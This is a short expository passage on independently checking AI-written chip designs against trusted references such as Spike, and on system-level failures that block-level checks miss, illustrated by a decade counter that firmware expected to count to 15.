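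A trusted reference can provide part of this independent check. Verkor had Spike and AMD had its old circuits, both of which existed before the AI-written code. An engineer without such a reference will have to do some of the independent checking personally.

Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a chip can fail once its parts and software run together, even if every block is correct and every formal property passes. For example, a decade counter can match its specification exactly and still be useless to firmware whose author expected it to count to 15.
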